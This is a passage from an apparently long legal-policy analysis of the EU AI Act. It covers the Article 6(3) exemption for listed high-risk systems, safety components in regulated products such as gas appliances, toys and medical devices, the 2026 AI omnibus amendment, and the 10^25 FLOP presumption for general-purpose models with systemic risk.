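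Negotiators reached the final deal in December after a session that Wachter puts at 36 hours. By then the main obstacles were the banned practices and the rules for general-purpose models. Since September, the exemption had gained a fourth condition, for systems that detect patterns in past decisions, and lost the words "of low complexity". Removing those words helps providers that use a complicated model for a simple job, such as a large language model that copies dates out of letters. The condition about confirming or improving a minor factor now covered improving the result of a completed human activity.

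### How a provider claims the exemption

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explain how providers should apply the final text. The exemption covers only systems on the Annex III list, so providers of AI in regulated products such as machinery cannot use it. A system must meet one of the four conditions and must not profile people. The Commission's rule against dividing a system into modules also applies here, even if one module would qualify on its own.

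The first condition covers narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting, reformatting or indexing. The Commission's example is software for visa files that scans documents, puts them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. The software would no longer qualify if it hid documents, labelled some as more useful than others or commented on the applicant's credibility.

Under the second condition, a system may improve the result of finished human work. It can make a text clearer or flag contradictions, but it cannot reach a substantially different answer. The Commission points out that lawmakers chose the word "improve" rather than "review". It adds that the improvement should not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. That limit is hard to apply to a tool that flags errors, which the Commission accepts as an example. If the tool finds a contradiction in a refusal of benefits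 and the official then grants them, the applicant's position has changed. The Commission may mean only that the tool must not make the change itself, but the draft does not make this clear.

The condition on patterns lets a system compare completed decisions with earlier ones and point out any that are unusual. The last condition covers preparatory tasks, which come before an assessment and have very little effect on it. For instance, a system may show an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim, because this is general information. If it recommends an answer to the claim, it is doing part of the assessment rather than preparing for it.

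The Commission reads all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of the general requirement in Article 6(3) that the system not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or likely behaviour. All AI is automated, so a provider has to ask whether its system uses personal data and whether it evaluates the person. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or a judgement. A customs system that scores a shipment's risk from its route and container number does not profile people, because it evaluates goods.

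The person profiled can be someone other than the person the decision is about. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them. It might meet the condition on patterns, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. This distinction is hard to apply to the Act's own example of an acceptable system, which looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, because it is not obvious how to study one teacher's grading without evaluating that teacher's behaviour. A provider would be safer reporting that certain grades look unusual without drawing any conclusion about the teacher.

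### A tool that sorts and a tool that ranks

Suppose a company sells two admissions products that the same school office could buy. The first sorts applications by the grade the child is applying for. The second ranks the applicants for each grade by how well they are likely to do.

The sorting tool reads the grade from the form and puts the application in the matching pile. It uses personal data but does not judge the child, so it does not profile. It performs a narrow procedural task, and the Commission gives an almost identical case as an example of a system that can qualify for the exemption. The provider can claim it and avoid the duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight. The provider must still document why the system is on the list, which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone, and then register the system.

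The ranking tool does not qualify for the exemption because it evaluates a child from personal data to predict how well the child will do. That is profiling, and systems that profile people cannot be exempted. Even without that ban, the Commission would not treat scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, because a high or low rank is a value judgement that can affect the decision. Ranking is not a preparatory task either, because it gives the admissions officer a specific evaluation of each case.

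Adding a reviewer would not exempt the ranking tool, because of the Commission's rule on human involvement, but moving the software to another point in the process can make a difference. If officers judged every application themselves and the software only corrected the spelling in their written reasons, it could qualify as improving finished work. It would then have a different function, and the provider would have given up the feature that most schools were presumably paying for.

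The negotiators considered human review when they chose the conditions. In Spain's September draft, they explained that preparatory tasks pose less risk because the steps that follow typically reduce it, which assumes that a person will later make a proper assessment. They also reasoned that software used to improve a human assessment only adds a layer to it. The exemption therefore reflects a mitigation that is normal for a kind of task, regardless of how well a particular office carries it out.

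The condition on patterns comes closer to giving credit for an actual mitigation. It allows the system to lead someone to change a completed decision, but only after "proper human review". The Commission says this review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and must consider the system's result together with the material behind the original decision. The system must explain any discrepancy it flags, so that the reviewer has something to examine.

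Suppose the school company sells a third product, which compares completed admissions decisions with those of earlier years and flags 50 of them as unusual. The product can be exempt if officers review those 50 applications again, but not if the instructions tell them to reverse every flagged decision automatically. Human review therefore decides the legal class here, although the Act tests what the provider intends rather than what officers do in practice. The invented hiring tool had the same problem with its recruiters, but here the problem covers a smaller area and arises only after a person has already made a decision.

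### Proportionality without a measure of risk

In paragraph 84 of the draft, the Commission describes the exemption as ensuring "case-specific proportionality". In paragraph 88, it says there is no separate assessment, beyond the four conditions, of whether a system poses a significant risk, or any risk. These statements are hard to reconcile if proportionality means that the duties attached to a system should match the harm it can do.

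Suppose the ranking tool improves and misjudges four of every 10,000 applicants instead of 400, and trained officers review every case. If each error does the same harm, its residual risk has fallen by at least 99%. The tool is still high-risk because its task has not changed. Now suppose the sorting tool puts 200 of every 10,000 applications in the wrong pile, and some of those children may miss a deadline. It would probably still be exempt, because the conditions for exemption depend on the task its provider intends, not on how often it fails. Authorities have other powers over AI systems that present a risk, but the provider would have none of the preventive duties that might have revealed the fault earlier.

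The Commission reads the conditions for exemption in Article 6(3) as a complete list, and this seems the better reading. A provider could argue that good mitigations also qualify a listed system for the exemption. The article exempts systems that pose no significant risk, "including by" not materially influencing a decision, and the word "including" suggests that there are other ways to pose no significant risk. But under the next sentence, the exemption applies where a system meets one of the conditions. If providers could also rely on a general test of significance, they would hardly need the conditions, and the exemption would in effect be the Parliament's 2023 version.

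Both paragraphs can be true in a limited sense. The exemption is case-specific in that someone looks at what an individual product does, not only at its field. It is proportionate on average if procedural and preparatory tasks cause less harm than scoring and ranking. But it does not match duties to each system's risk, so "task-specific" would have been a more accurate description.

This limit is also the exemption's main advantage over the version the Parliament adopted in 2023. A provider can usually tell whether its software ranks people by examining the software. Showing that the harm is insignificant would require a definition of "significant" and an estimate of residual risk, which would be as hard to check as the hiring tool's. Some cases, such as the error-flagging tool, are still doubtful under the conditions, but the dispute is narrowed to something an official can check.

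### The argument after the Act became law

The dispute continued over the Commission's overdue guidelines. In its first consultation on them in 2025, the Commission asked for examples of systems that should or should not count as high-risk. The CCBE, which represents European bars and law societies, emphasised in its response (CCBE, 2025) that a system which profiles people is always high-risk, and applied this rule to law enforcement. DOT Europe had tried to narrow the same rule two years earlier.

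The 2026 draft guidance drew new objections. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, wanted clearer interpretations of key provisions. The group warned that several of the draft's examples could lead authorities and companies to apply the law inconsistently. This is a serious criticism, because the guidance is meant to make classification predictable. Unlike the campaigners in 2023, CDT Europe accepted that an exemption exists and focused on its scope.

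The complaints of companies and campaigners partly overlap. The policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* lists general support for classifying systems by risk, but also uncertainty and burden in practice and a danger of loopholes and misclassification. Narrower conditions for the exemption might close some loopholes but would bring more harmless systems into the high-risk class. A longer list of examples would help both groups if the examples are consistent. A longer Bertelsmann Stiftung study, also titled *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, describes the wider dispute over the AI Act and other digital laws as "highly political".

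Lawmakers amended the Act itself in 2026 through a regulation usually called the AI omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) presents it as part of the Commission's programme to simplify EU rules. Negotiators agreed on it on 7 May, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June. It delayed the duties for listed systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. The National Law Review reported that the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

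As a result, no authority has yet had to decide whether a provider qualified for the exemption while the duties were in force. Wachter predicted in 2024 that authorities might lack the time and resources to test providers' claims. The campaigners predicted that companies would exempt themselves from the law. Both predictions are plausible, but there is no enforcement record to compare them with yet.

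The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would also have ended the duty to register exempted systems, while keeping the duty to document the assessment. This would have saved each provider little work, since an entry under the September 2023 draft needed only contact details, the system's name and purpose, the condition the provider relied on and a short summary of its reasons. The loss to everyone else would have been larger, because an authority can ask for a provider's documents only if it knows that the system exists, and a provider that has decided it is exempt has little reason to draw attention to itself.

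The registration duty appears to have survived. Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft guidelines already use the dates agreed on 7 May, and in them the Commission still requires providers to register exempted systems. It also encourages customers to look up a system in the database before buying it. A school considering the sorting tool could then see which condition the company had claimed and ask why.

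### Whether bargaining made the line worse

The negotiated exemption is more complicated than the Commission's 2021 proposal and easier to abuse, but it is also more accurate because it excludes clerical software that the proposal would have covered. For comparing thresholds, it is more useful to ask whether a technical body would have written a better exemption.

Negotiation clearly improved the text in some respects. The Council's phrase "purely accessory" was vague, and the Parliament's test of significant risk would have required evidence that few providers have. The four conditions are more concrete than either. The Council had also wanted to exempt very small and small companies from the entries on credit scoring and on life and health insurance, though a company's size had little to do with risk. Negotiation removed this exemption. Spain proposed dropping it in September 2023 "in the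 spirit of compromise", and added that the harm to people's rights would not depend on the size of the company.

The loss of the three-month review is the best evidence that bargaining did damage. The Parliament's text combined a loose test with an early check by an authority. The final Act has a tighter test but no early check. That may be a fair exchange, but lawmakers could have combined the tighter test with the early check. An authority that received a one-page notice about the ranking tool could have objected within weeks, before many schools had used it. Reviewing notices would have cost money, and some authorities might have let the three months pass without reading them, but providers would still have had to expect that an authority might read theirs.

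A technical assessment would not have settled the matter either, because the evidence was missing. Ljupcho Grozdanovski and Jérôme De Cooman criticised the list's weak empirical basis in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (2023), and the exemption has the same weakness. Nobody measured how much harm procedural tools cause compared with tools that rank people, so the exemption's conditions rest on a reasonable guess about how decisions work. Experts would have had no better data for that guess, and voters could not have removed them for getting it wrong.

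The line has some legitimacy because elected institutions drew it, though less than it might have had. The Parliament voted on its version in public and the governments adopted theirs openly, but the two sides then negotiated in closed meetings. Spain's notes were restricted documents, and the lawyers' informal paper entered the public register after Schmalenberger asked for it. Citizens could see the opening positions and the result, but they had little chance to object during the negotiations.

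The history also qualifies the critics' claim about fixed thresholds. Much of the dispute was over how far providers could depart from the list by assessing their own products, and the groups that most distrusted industry defended the fixed rule. If mitigations had counted at the classification stage, the parties would also have had to agree on which ones counted and how much proof a provider needed.

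The Commission can change the conditions later, but it must meet a stricter standard than lawmakers set for themselves. To add or loosen a condition, it needs "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems outside the present conditions pose no significant risk. The register could supply part of that evidence by showing how many providers rely on each condition. It will not show whether they were right to do so, because providers give their full assessments only to authorities that ask for them.

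## AI in machinery, toys, medical devices and other regulated products

AI in a lift, a toy or a medical device can be high-risk under the AI Act without appearing on the Annex III list. Article 6(1) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if the law on that product requires a third party to assess the product before sale. Annex I lists the relevant safety laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft.

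The third party is normally a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a member state has approved. The AI Act relies on this requirement and so adopts lawmakers' earlier judgement about which products are dangerous enough to need outside scrutiny. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that the Act does not change a product's risk profile. A manufacturer of lifts or pacemakers therefore usually knows whether its product meets the second condition before it adds any AI. Many providers have less certainty under Annex III.

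The first condition is less predictable. The Commission treats "safety component" as having its own meaning in the AI Act, so a manufacturer cannot rely on the definition in the law on lifts or machinery. A later software update or a remote service can also be a safety component, even if it didn't come with the product.

### Two routes to "safety component"

Article 3(14) sets two tests for a safety component, and they depend on different evidence. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

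A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce such risks. The European Commission's examples include a system that monitors gas concentrations in equipment for explosive atmospheres and triggers a shutdown. An official can check this intention in the provider's documents, as they can for the listed uses.

The failure route applies whatever the provider intended. A lift company may use AI to time the closing of the doors to make the lift run efficiently, but a fault could injure a passenger. The Commission gives similar examples of lane assistance in cars and a crop sprayer that fails to account for people nearby. The evidence for this route is the system's architecture and an analysis of its possible failures and their effects. The danger must be more than theoretical, and inconvenience or purely financial loss does not count. An AI system that recommends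 music in a toy is not a safety component by either route, since if it fails, the child just hears the wrong song.

The failure route requires a concrete assessment of the individual product, which is mostly unnecessary under the Annex III list. A manufacturer's mitigations could therefore affect how the system is classified.

### A gas appliance with a separate cut-off

In paragraph 43 of the draft, the European Commission considers an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Although efficiency is not a safety function, the system is a safety component if the appliance is designed so that a failure of the system could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. A system that only schedules heating around a household's habits is not a safety component if its failure could cause nothing worse than a cold room or a higher bill.

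The manufacturer could add a separate, non-AI cut-off that closes the gas valve when a sensor detects carbon monoxide. The Commission does not say whether the efficiency system would then still be a safety component.

The reference to the product's design supports taking the cut-off into account. If the valve closes whenever the AI misjudges the mixture of gas and air, the household loses its heating, much as it would if the heating schedule were faulty. The Commission also asks whether a failure would endanger someone "in the product context", and the cut-off is part of that context because the appliance is sold with it.

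On the other reading, the cut-off is a mitigation and belongs in the later assessment of residual risk. The Commission defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and one of its examples is an AI system that causes a product to "enter or remain in an unsafe state". An appliance producing carbon monoxide has entered an unsafe state, even if the cut-off ends that state a few seconds later. The Court of Justice's reasoning in the wind farm case also supports this reading, because a manufacturer that relies on a cut-off accepts that the appliance would be dangerous without one.

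Some invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose that, among a million appliances, the AI causes a dangerous mixture 100 times a year and the cut-off fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the two failures are independent, a household is exposed about once every ten years across all the appliances. On the second reading, the 100 faults a year put the system in the class. On the first, the manufacturer would argue that one exposure in ten years is close to a theoretical possibility, but the draft sets no limit on how rare a danger must be to count as theoretical.

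Some cases might depend on the type of protection. If a fixed mechanical part prevents the AI from ever setting a dangerous mixture, the AI can't put the appliance in an unsafe state, and the system falls outside the class under both readings. A sensor that reacts after carbon monoxide has formed is harder to classify. In either design, an inspector can make the AI fail in a laboratory and see what happens, so the protection is much easier to verify than the recruiters' reviews in the hiring example.

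Law firms have not resolved this question for their clients either. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) repeats the gas example but omits the phrase about the product's design, which the argument for the cut-off relies on. The European Commission has said its examples are not exhaustive and it may update them, so it could still add an example with a cut-off.

### Classified for reducing danger

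Under the safety-function route, an AI system can be high-risk because its purpose is to reduce danger. The gas monitor in the Commission's example is itself a mitigation. A simple detector with a fixed alarm level is not AI, so a factory that uses one has no duties for it under the AI Act. If the factory's supplier develops an AI monitor that detects leaks earlier, the supplier may have to document, test and manage it as a high-risk system. Some suppliers might therefore keep selling the simple detector, even if the AI monitor would prevent more accidents.

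There is still a good reason for the rule. Workers rely on a gas monitor, and their employer may drop other precautions because of it. A monitor that misses one leak in 50 could then leave them worse off than a crude detector they never fully trusted. The provider of a protective system should have to show that it works, as the heavier duties require.

A backup does not help a provider avoid classification under this route, which depends on intention. The European Commission even includes an AI system that only supervises another safety device. Relabelling the monitor as a convenience feature would probably not help either, because a missed leak would leave the equipment in an unsafe state, and the system would then qualify under the failure route.

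The cut-off for the gas appliance shows how the two routes interact. A cut-off with an ordinary sensor might take the efficiency system out of the high-risk class on the first reading. But a cut-off that uses AI is itself a safety component, so the manufacturer would still have a high-risk system, now the cut-off instead of the efficiency system.

### Following a standard does not change the class

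Some product laws let a manufacturer check its own product instead of using a notified body if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has officially recognised. The toy safety law, for example, allows this if published standards cover all the relevant safety requirements and the manufacturer applies them.

Suppose a company makes a ride-on toy car with an AI system that brakes before obstacles, and the company applies every relevant standard. Under Article 6(1), the braking system is high-risk only if the product is "required to undergo" third-party assessment. The company could argue that the law allows an alternative to that assessment, so the assessment is not required and the braking system is not high-risk.

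In paragraphs 57 to 59, the European Commission rejects this argument. It says the option gives manufacturers flexibility in how they show compliance but no discretion over the risk class. It considers it decisive that product law subjects the product to enhanced scrutiny, and it counts compulsory standards as such scrutiny. The recitals to the toy safety law support this position by stating that a manufacturer's choice of procedure should not affect classification. The Commission applies the same reasoning to machinery.

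A recital about toys is weak authority for other products, but the alternative would be worse, because two companies could sell identical cars and only the one that had paid for an outside assessment would have a high-risk system. Following a standard is also a way to reduce risk, or at least to show that the risk is low. If following one removed a product from the high-risk class, the classification would depend on the manufacturer's mitigations.

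Under the July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a manufacturer no longer has to hire a notified body just because its AI system is high-risk. However, to assess its own product, it must also follow harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications where these apply, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Most of those standards are still unfinished, so the toy car company could not yet use this option, although the law would allow it.

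The amendment also excludes products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. This helps makers of connected appliances, whose products might otherwise have met the second condition because of radio rules.

### Two answers in medical software

Long before the AI Act, regulators of medical software had to decide whether mitigations should affect a product's class. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s answer was the opposite of the one in an international standard.

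In 2005 the FDA published its *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software Contained in Medical Devices*, which told manufacturers how much documentation to send the agency before selling a device. The amount depended on the software's level of concern, which was major if a failure could cause death or serious injury, moderate if it could cause minor injury, and minor if injury was unlikely. Manufacturers had to determine this level "prior to mitigation of hazards". The FDA explained that ordinary statistics cannot give the probability of a software failure because software faults are systematic, meaning that faulty code does the same wrong thing whenever the same conditions arise. It therefore recommended that manufacturers assume the software would fail and judge the risk by the severity of the result.

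The FDA replaced this guidance in 2023 with *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*, which sets two levels of documentation, Basic and Enhanced. A device needs Enhanced documentation if a failure or flaw in its software could present a hazardous situation with a "probable risk of death or serious injury", and the manufacturer must assess that risk "prior to implementation of risk control measures". The word "probable" excludes purely hypothetical dangers, somewhat as the Commission excludes theoretical ones, but the manufacturer still cannot count its controls when assessing the risk. This makes sense for a documentation rule, because the agency's reviewers need the detailed file partly to judge whether the controls work.

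IEC 62304, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers how companies develop and maintain medical software. It has three safety classes, from A to C, and the higher classes require more design records and testing. The first edition, from 2006, let a manufacturer lower the class by one step if a hardware control reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The 2015 amendment goes further, placing software in class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if any resulting risk is acceptable after considering controls "external to the software system". If the risk is still unacceptable, the class depends on whether the possible injury is serious. These controls can be hardware, independent software or health care procedures, and a manufacturer may add them after an initial classification and then reclassify the software.

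In a hypothetical infusion pump, a software fault could deliver ten times the prescribed dose and kill the patient if a separate mechanical limiter didn't keep the flow at a safe rate. The FDA's guidance bases the documentation level on the risk without the limiter, so the pump needs Enhanced documentation, the larger file. Under IEC 62304, the same software can be in class A, which requires the lightest development process, if the limiter makes the remaining risk acceptable.

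Both approaches assume that the software will fail, so under IEC 62304 manufacturers can't lower the class by claiming that their code is reliable. They can lower it only with safeguards that protect the patient when the software fails. A check inside the same software does not count, presumably because one fault could disable both. In the gas example, the class would depend only on whether the cut-off was good enough, which an engineer can test, and not on the estimate of 100 faults a year.

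IEC 62304 is therefore the better model for the gas appliance, if the EU decides to count the cut-off. It is less convincing when the safeguard is a health care procedure. A hospital may tell nurses to check every dose, but the pump's manufacturer knows as little about how carefully they do it as the seller of the hiring tool knows about recruiters.

The consequences of classification also differ. The FDA's levels affect how much documentation a manufacturer files, and the IEC classes affect how it develops its software, but neither determines whether device law applies. In the EU, the classification of a gas appliance's efficiency system determines whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, so an error is more expensive for the manufacturer. The appliance needs an outside assessment anyway, though, which reduces the extra burden of those duties.

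### The 2026 dispute over product laws

How the AI Act's high-risk duties apply also depends on which section of Annex I covers the product. They apply directly to products in Section A. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the Act leaves most of the duties to the product laws, which the EU is supposed to update with similar requirements.

During the negotiations on the AI omnibus, the European Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A to Section B. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a restricted note of 17 April, reports "no support in the Council" for such a radical change. National governments warned that the move would leave medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery largely free of the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future, and would create inconsistent rules across sectors and less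 legal certainty.

The member state chairing the Council instead proposed a compromise with a narrower definition of "safety component", guidelines on combining the two sets of procedures, and a way to switch off particular AI Act duties where product law already gave equal protection. It also asked the other governments whether they would go further if the Parliament was not satisfied. The most generous of the four options in the note included moving some laws, "for example the Machinery Regulation", to Section B.

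Only machinery was moved out of the AI Act's full duties, a change that European Parliament Research presented as removing overlapping requirements. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the practical benefit is that manufacturers will not, in principle, need separate assessments of an AI safety component under the AI Act and of the complete machine. Legal 500 confirms that medical devices, toys and lifts remain under the full duties.

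An AI system in a machine can still be high-risk, because Article 6(1) continues to apply to machinery, but the duties move from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to that regulation, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. This addresses the governments' warning only if the requirements apply on time. The Commission was late with its guidelines on high-risk systems, and a similar delay here would leave AI in machinery with only the ordinary machinery rules.

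There is no obvious risk-based reason for treating machinery differently. The recitals cite the sector's "specific nature" and possible overlaps between the two laws, but medical device manufacturers could make the same points about their sector. Judging by the April note, the move looks more like a concession to the Parliament than the result of comparing how dangerous the products are. That supports the critics' complaint about political bargaining, although the dispute was mainly about which law should contain the duties and did not involve mitigations.

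The new definition of "safety component" may also change less than the negotiators intended. The Council's note says the definition would "clearly reduce the number of AI systems" in the high-risk class. The final text excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of comfort, efficiency and similar functions, but a system still qualifies if its failure "would endanger health and safety". The Commission's draft guidelines had already reached much the same result under the old wording. A system whose failure damages only property may be an exception, because the new sentence about failure does not mention property, although the general definition still does.

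For the gas appliance, a lawyer could argue that "would endanger" is harder to meet than the draft guidelines' "could", and that a working cut-off means a failure would not endanger anyone. Nothing in the amendment suggests that lawmakers chose the word for that purpose. The Commission needs to revise this part of its draft anyway, because it quotes the old definition.

The April draft allowed the Commission to limit the AI Act's duties where product law gave equal protection, but the final text requires it to adopt rules on this by 2 August 2027. As with changes to the Annex III list, only protection that the law requires will count, not one manufacturer's better design. Before that deadline, the medical device, toy and lift industries can try to persuade the Commission that the laws covering their products already protect people as well as the AI Act does.

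## The EU computing threshold for general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can serve thousands of purposes, so a list of uses or products is a poor way to classify it. For these models, the AI Act measures the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to the class with systemic risk. The European Commission does not let providers rebut that presumption by pointing to their mitigations.

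### From computation to systemic risk

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure before a model exists, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider proves otherwise. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and could spread through the many products that rely on a model.

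Providers in this class must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Other providers of general-purpose models mostly have documentation and copyright duties. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) include a formula for estimating training computation. For many large language models, the computation is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The 6 is there because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to correct the parameters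 takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 20% above the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would not apply.

A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At the peak speed and 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in one example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about 28 days to train the model with 20 trillion tokens.

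The provider must count all the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including any that updates its parameters. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests updates its parameters, so it adds to the total even though it is a mitigation, and could in principle push a model just below the threshold over it. Computation used for red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, does not count.

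Suppose two companies each train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. One trains its model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, filters the answers and sells access only to vetted customers, while the other does none of this. The same presumption applies to both models. The difference matters only afterwards, because the first company has already done some of what the law requires.

### Notification and challenge

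A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. Because companies plan and reserve computing resources before a large training run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins. The notification gives this estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider reached it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must still monitor its computing use throughout the model's life.

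The provider can contest the classification in the same notification by arguing, under Article 52(2), that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". It can use benchmark results to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or forecasts if training is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capabilities, such as the model's architecture and the tools it will use.

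The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This is likely to be harder the further a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission considers the size of the excess. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file.

The duties continue during the challenge. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, it treats the duties as having applied since the model met the condition for classification. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

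The model in the example would cross the threshold on about the 24th day of its 28-day run. The guidelines set no deadline for the Commission to decide a challenge. If it took three months to accept one, the provider would have to comply in the meantime, even though its model turned out not to belong in the class. Requiring compliance during the review burdens a provider with a good case, but it also prevents providers from postponing their duties by filing weak challenges.

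### Why mitigations do not take a model out of the class

Paragraph 40 of the guidelines covers cases where a provider accepts that its model has high-impact capabilities but argues that the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission says that mitigations "already or planned to be implemented" are not suitable grounds for excluding a model from the systemic-risk class. It reasons that the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continuously assess and mitigate. The provider can count these mitigations towards its Article 55 duty to mitigate risks.

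Taken alone, this reasoning is nearly circular, because it assumes that a mitigated model still poses systemic risks, which is what the provider denies. One better reason for the rule is timing. Notification often comes before training, so the careful company would be asking for credit for refusals it had not yet trained and filters it had not yet written. The model's capabilities are also uncertain at that point, but the company can at least forecast them from how performance has grown with scale.

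Mitigations can also stop working after release. Suppose the careful company's safeguards block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, until someone publishes a way of rewording requests that gets 40 of every 100 through. The model then gives 40 times as many dangerous answers, although neither the model nor its training computation has changed. A provider whose model is in the systemic-risk class has to keep assessing it and should notice. If the safeguards had taken the model out of the class, the systemic-risk rules would not require its provider to keep assessing it.

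The provider could answer that the Commission might accept its mitigations on condition that the provider report any failures to it. The existing rule on renotification would support such an arrangement. But the arrangement would work only if the provider kept looking for failures, so the Commission would probably have to require testing, which is one of the main duties the provider had avoided.

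The wording of Article 52(2) is a more serious difficulty. It refers to a model's "specific characteristics" without limiting these to capabilities, and in paragraph 33 the European Commission accepts that a model with high-impact capabilities may exceptionally pose no systemic risk. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission also allows providers to argue that a model poses no systemic risk "for other reasons". If mitigations never count, it is hard to think what those reasons could be. A provider might say that its model has very few users, but if the provider has deliberately restricted access, that is a mitigation too.

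How convincing this objection is depends on the mitigation. Vetting customers is a business decision and an output filter is separate software, so neither is naturally a characteristic of the model. Refusal training is a better candidate because it changes the model's parameters. But it mostly teaches the model not to use an ability it still has, and others may be able to reverse the training, especially if the provider publishes the parameters, as Meta did with Llama 3 405B. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that this model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

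Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to classify. If a provider leaves out research on altering viruses, the model may never learn how to do it. The Commission lists "data curation" among the information that may bear on capabilities, so a provider could present this mitigation as evidence of what its model cannot do. That might not help the provider much, because a model without knowledge of viruses can still match the most advanced models in programming. The Commission seems to distinguish mitigations that remove an ability from those that restrict its use, and it could have made paragraph 40 clearer by saying so.

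The Commission's reading is probably right overall, mainly because of the word "exceptionally". Leading developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests, so an exception for mitigated models could cover most models in the class. But the guidelines, like the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, are not binding.

Anthropic, an American developer, has limited its model Claude Mythos to vetted partners, partly to reduce the risk that criminals would use it to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* discusses this restriction as a way of mitigating systemic risk under the AI Act. Under paragraph 40, the restriction would count towards Anthropic's duty to mitigate but could not take Mythos out of the class. This seems sensible, since Anthropic restricted access because it considered the model's abilities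 dangerous. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the wind farm cable.

### How much a provider can know in advance

A provider can estimate its training computation before it has a model or customers. The seller of the hypothetical hiring tool could not estimate the tool's residual risk that early, and many providers cannot easily tell whether their systems are covered by Annex III. The European Commission chose computation partly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate".

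The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so a model reported at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP may have used between 0.84 and 1.56 × 10^25. If a provider's estimate is between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. A cautious provider in that range would probably notify the Commission, but another might look for an acceptable method that gives a lower figure.

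A model below the threshold can still be in the class, because the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It bases the designation on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, autonomy and number of users. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. Six months later, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

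The Act's general test can also cover models that its computing presumption misses. A very efficient model could match the most advanced ones with less than 10^25 FLOP, which would give it high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1). The Commission says in paragraph 27 that a model is in the class as soon as it meets that condition, but adds in a footnote that, for now, only the computing threshold and a related threshold for modified models trigger the duty to notify. The efficient model's provider could therefore have duties without having crossed either threshold.

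In paragraph 38, the Commission adds that high-impact capabilities are not "a fixed level of capabilities", because the most advanced models keep improving. A model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP was probably among the best in the world in 2023, but a few years later its provider may be able to show that it is well behind the best. The presumption still applies, but it becomes easier to rebut. As more ordinary models cross the threshold, more providers may have to prove that their models don't belong in the class.

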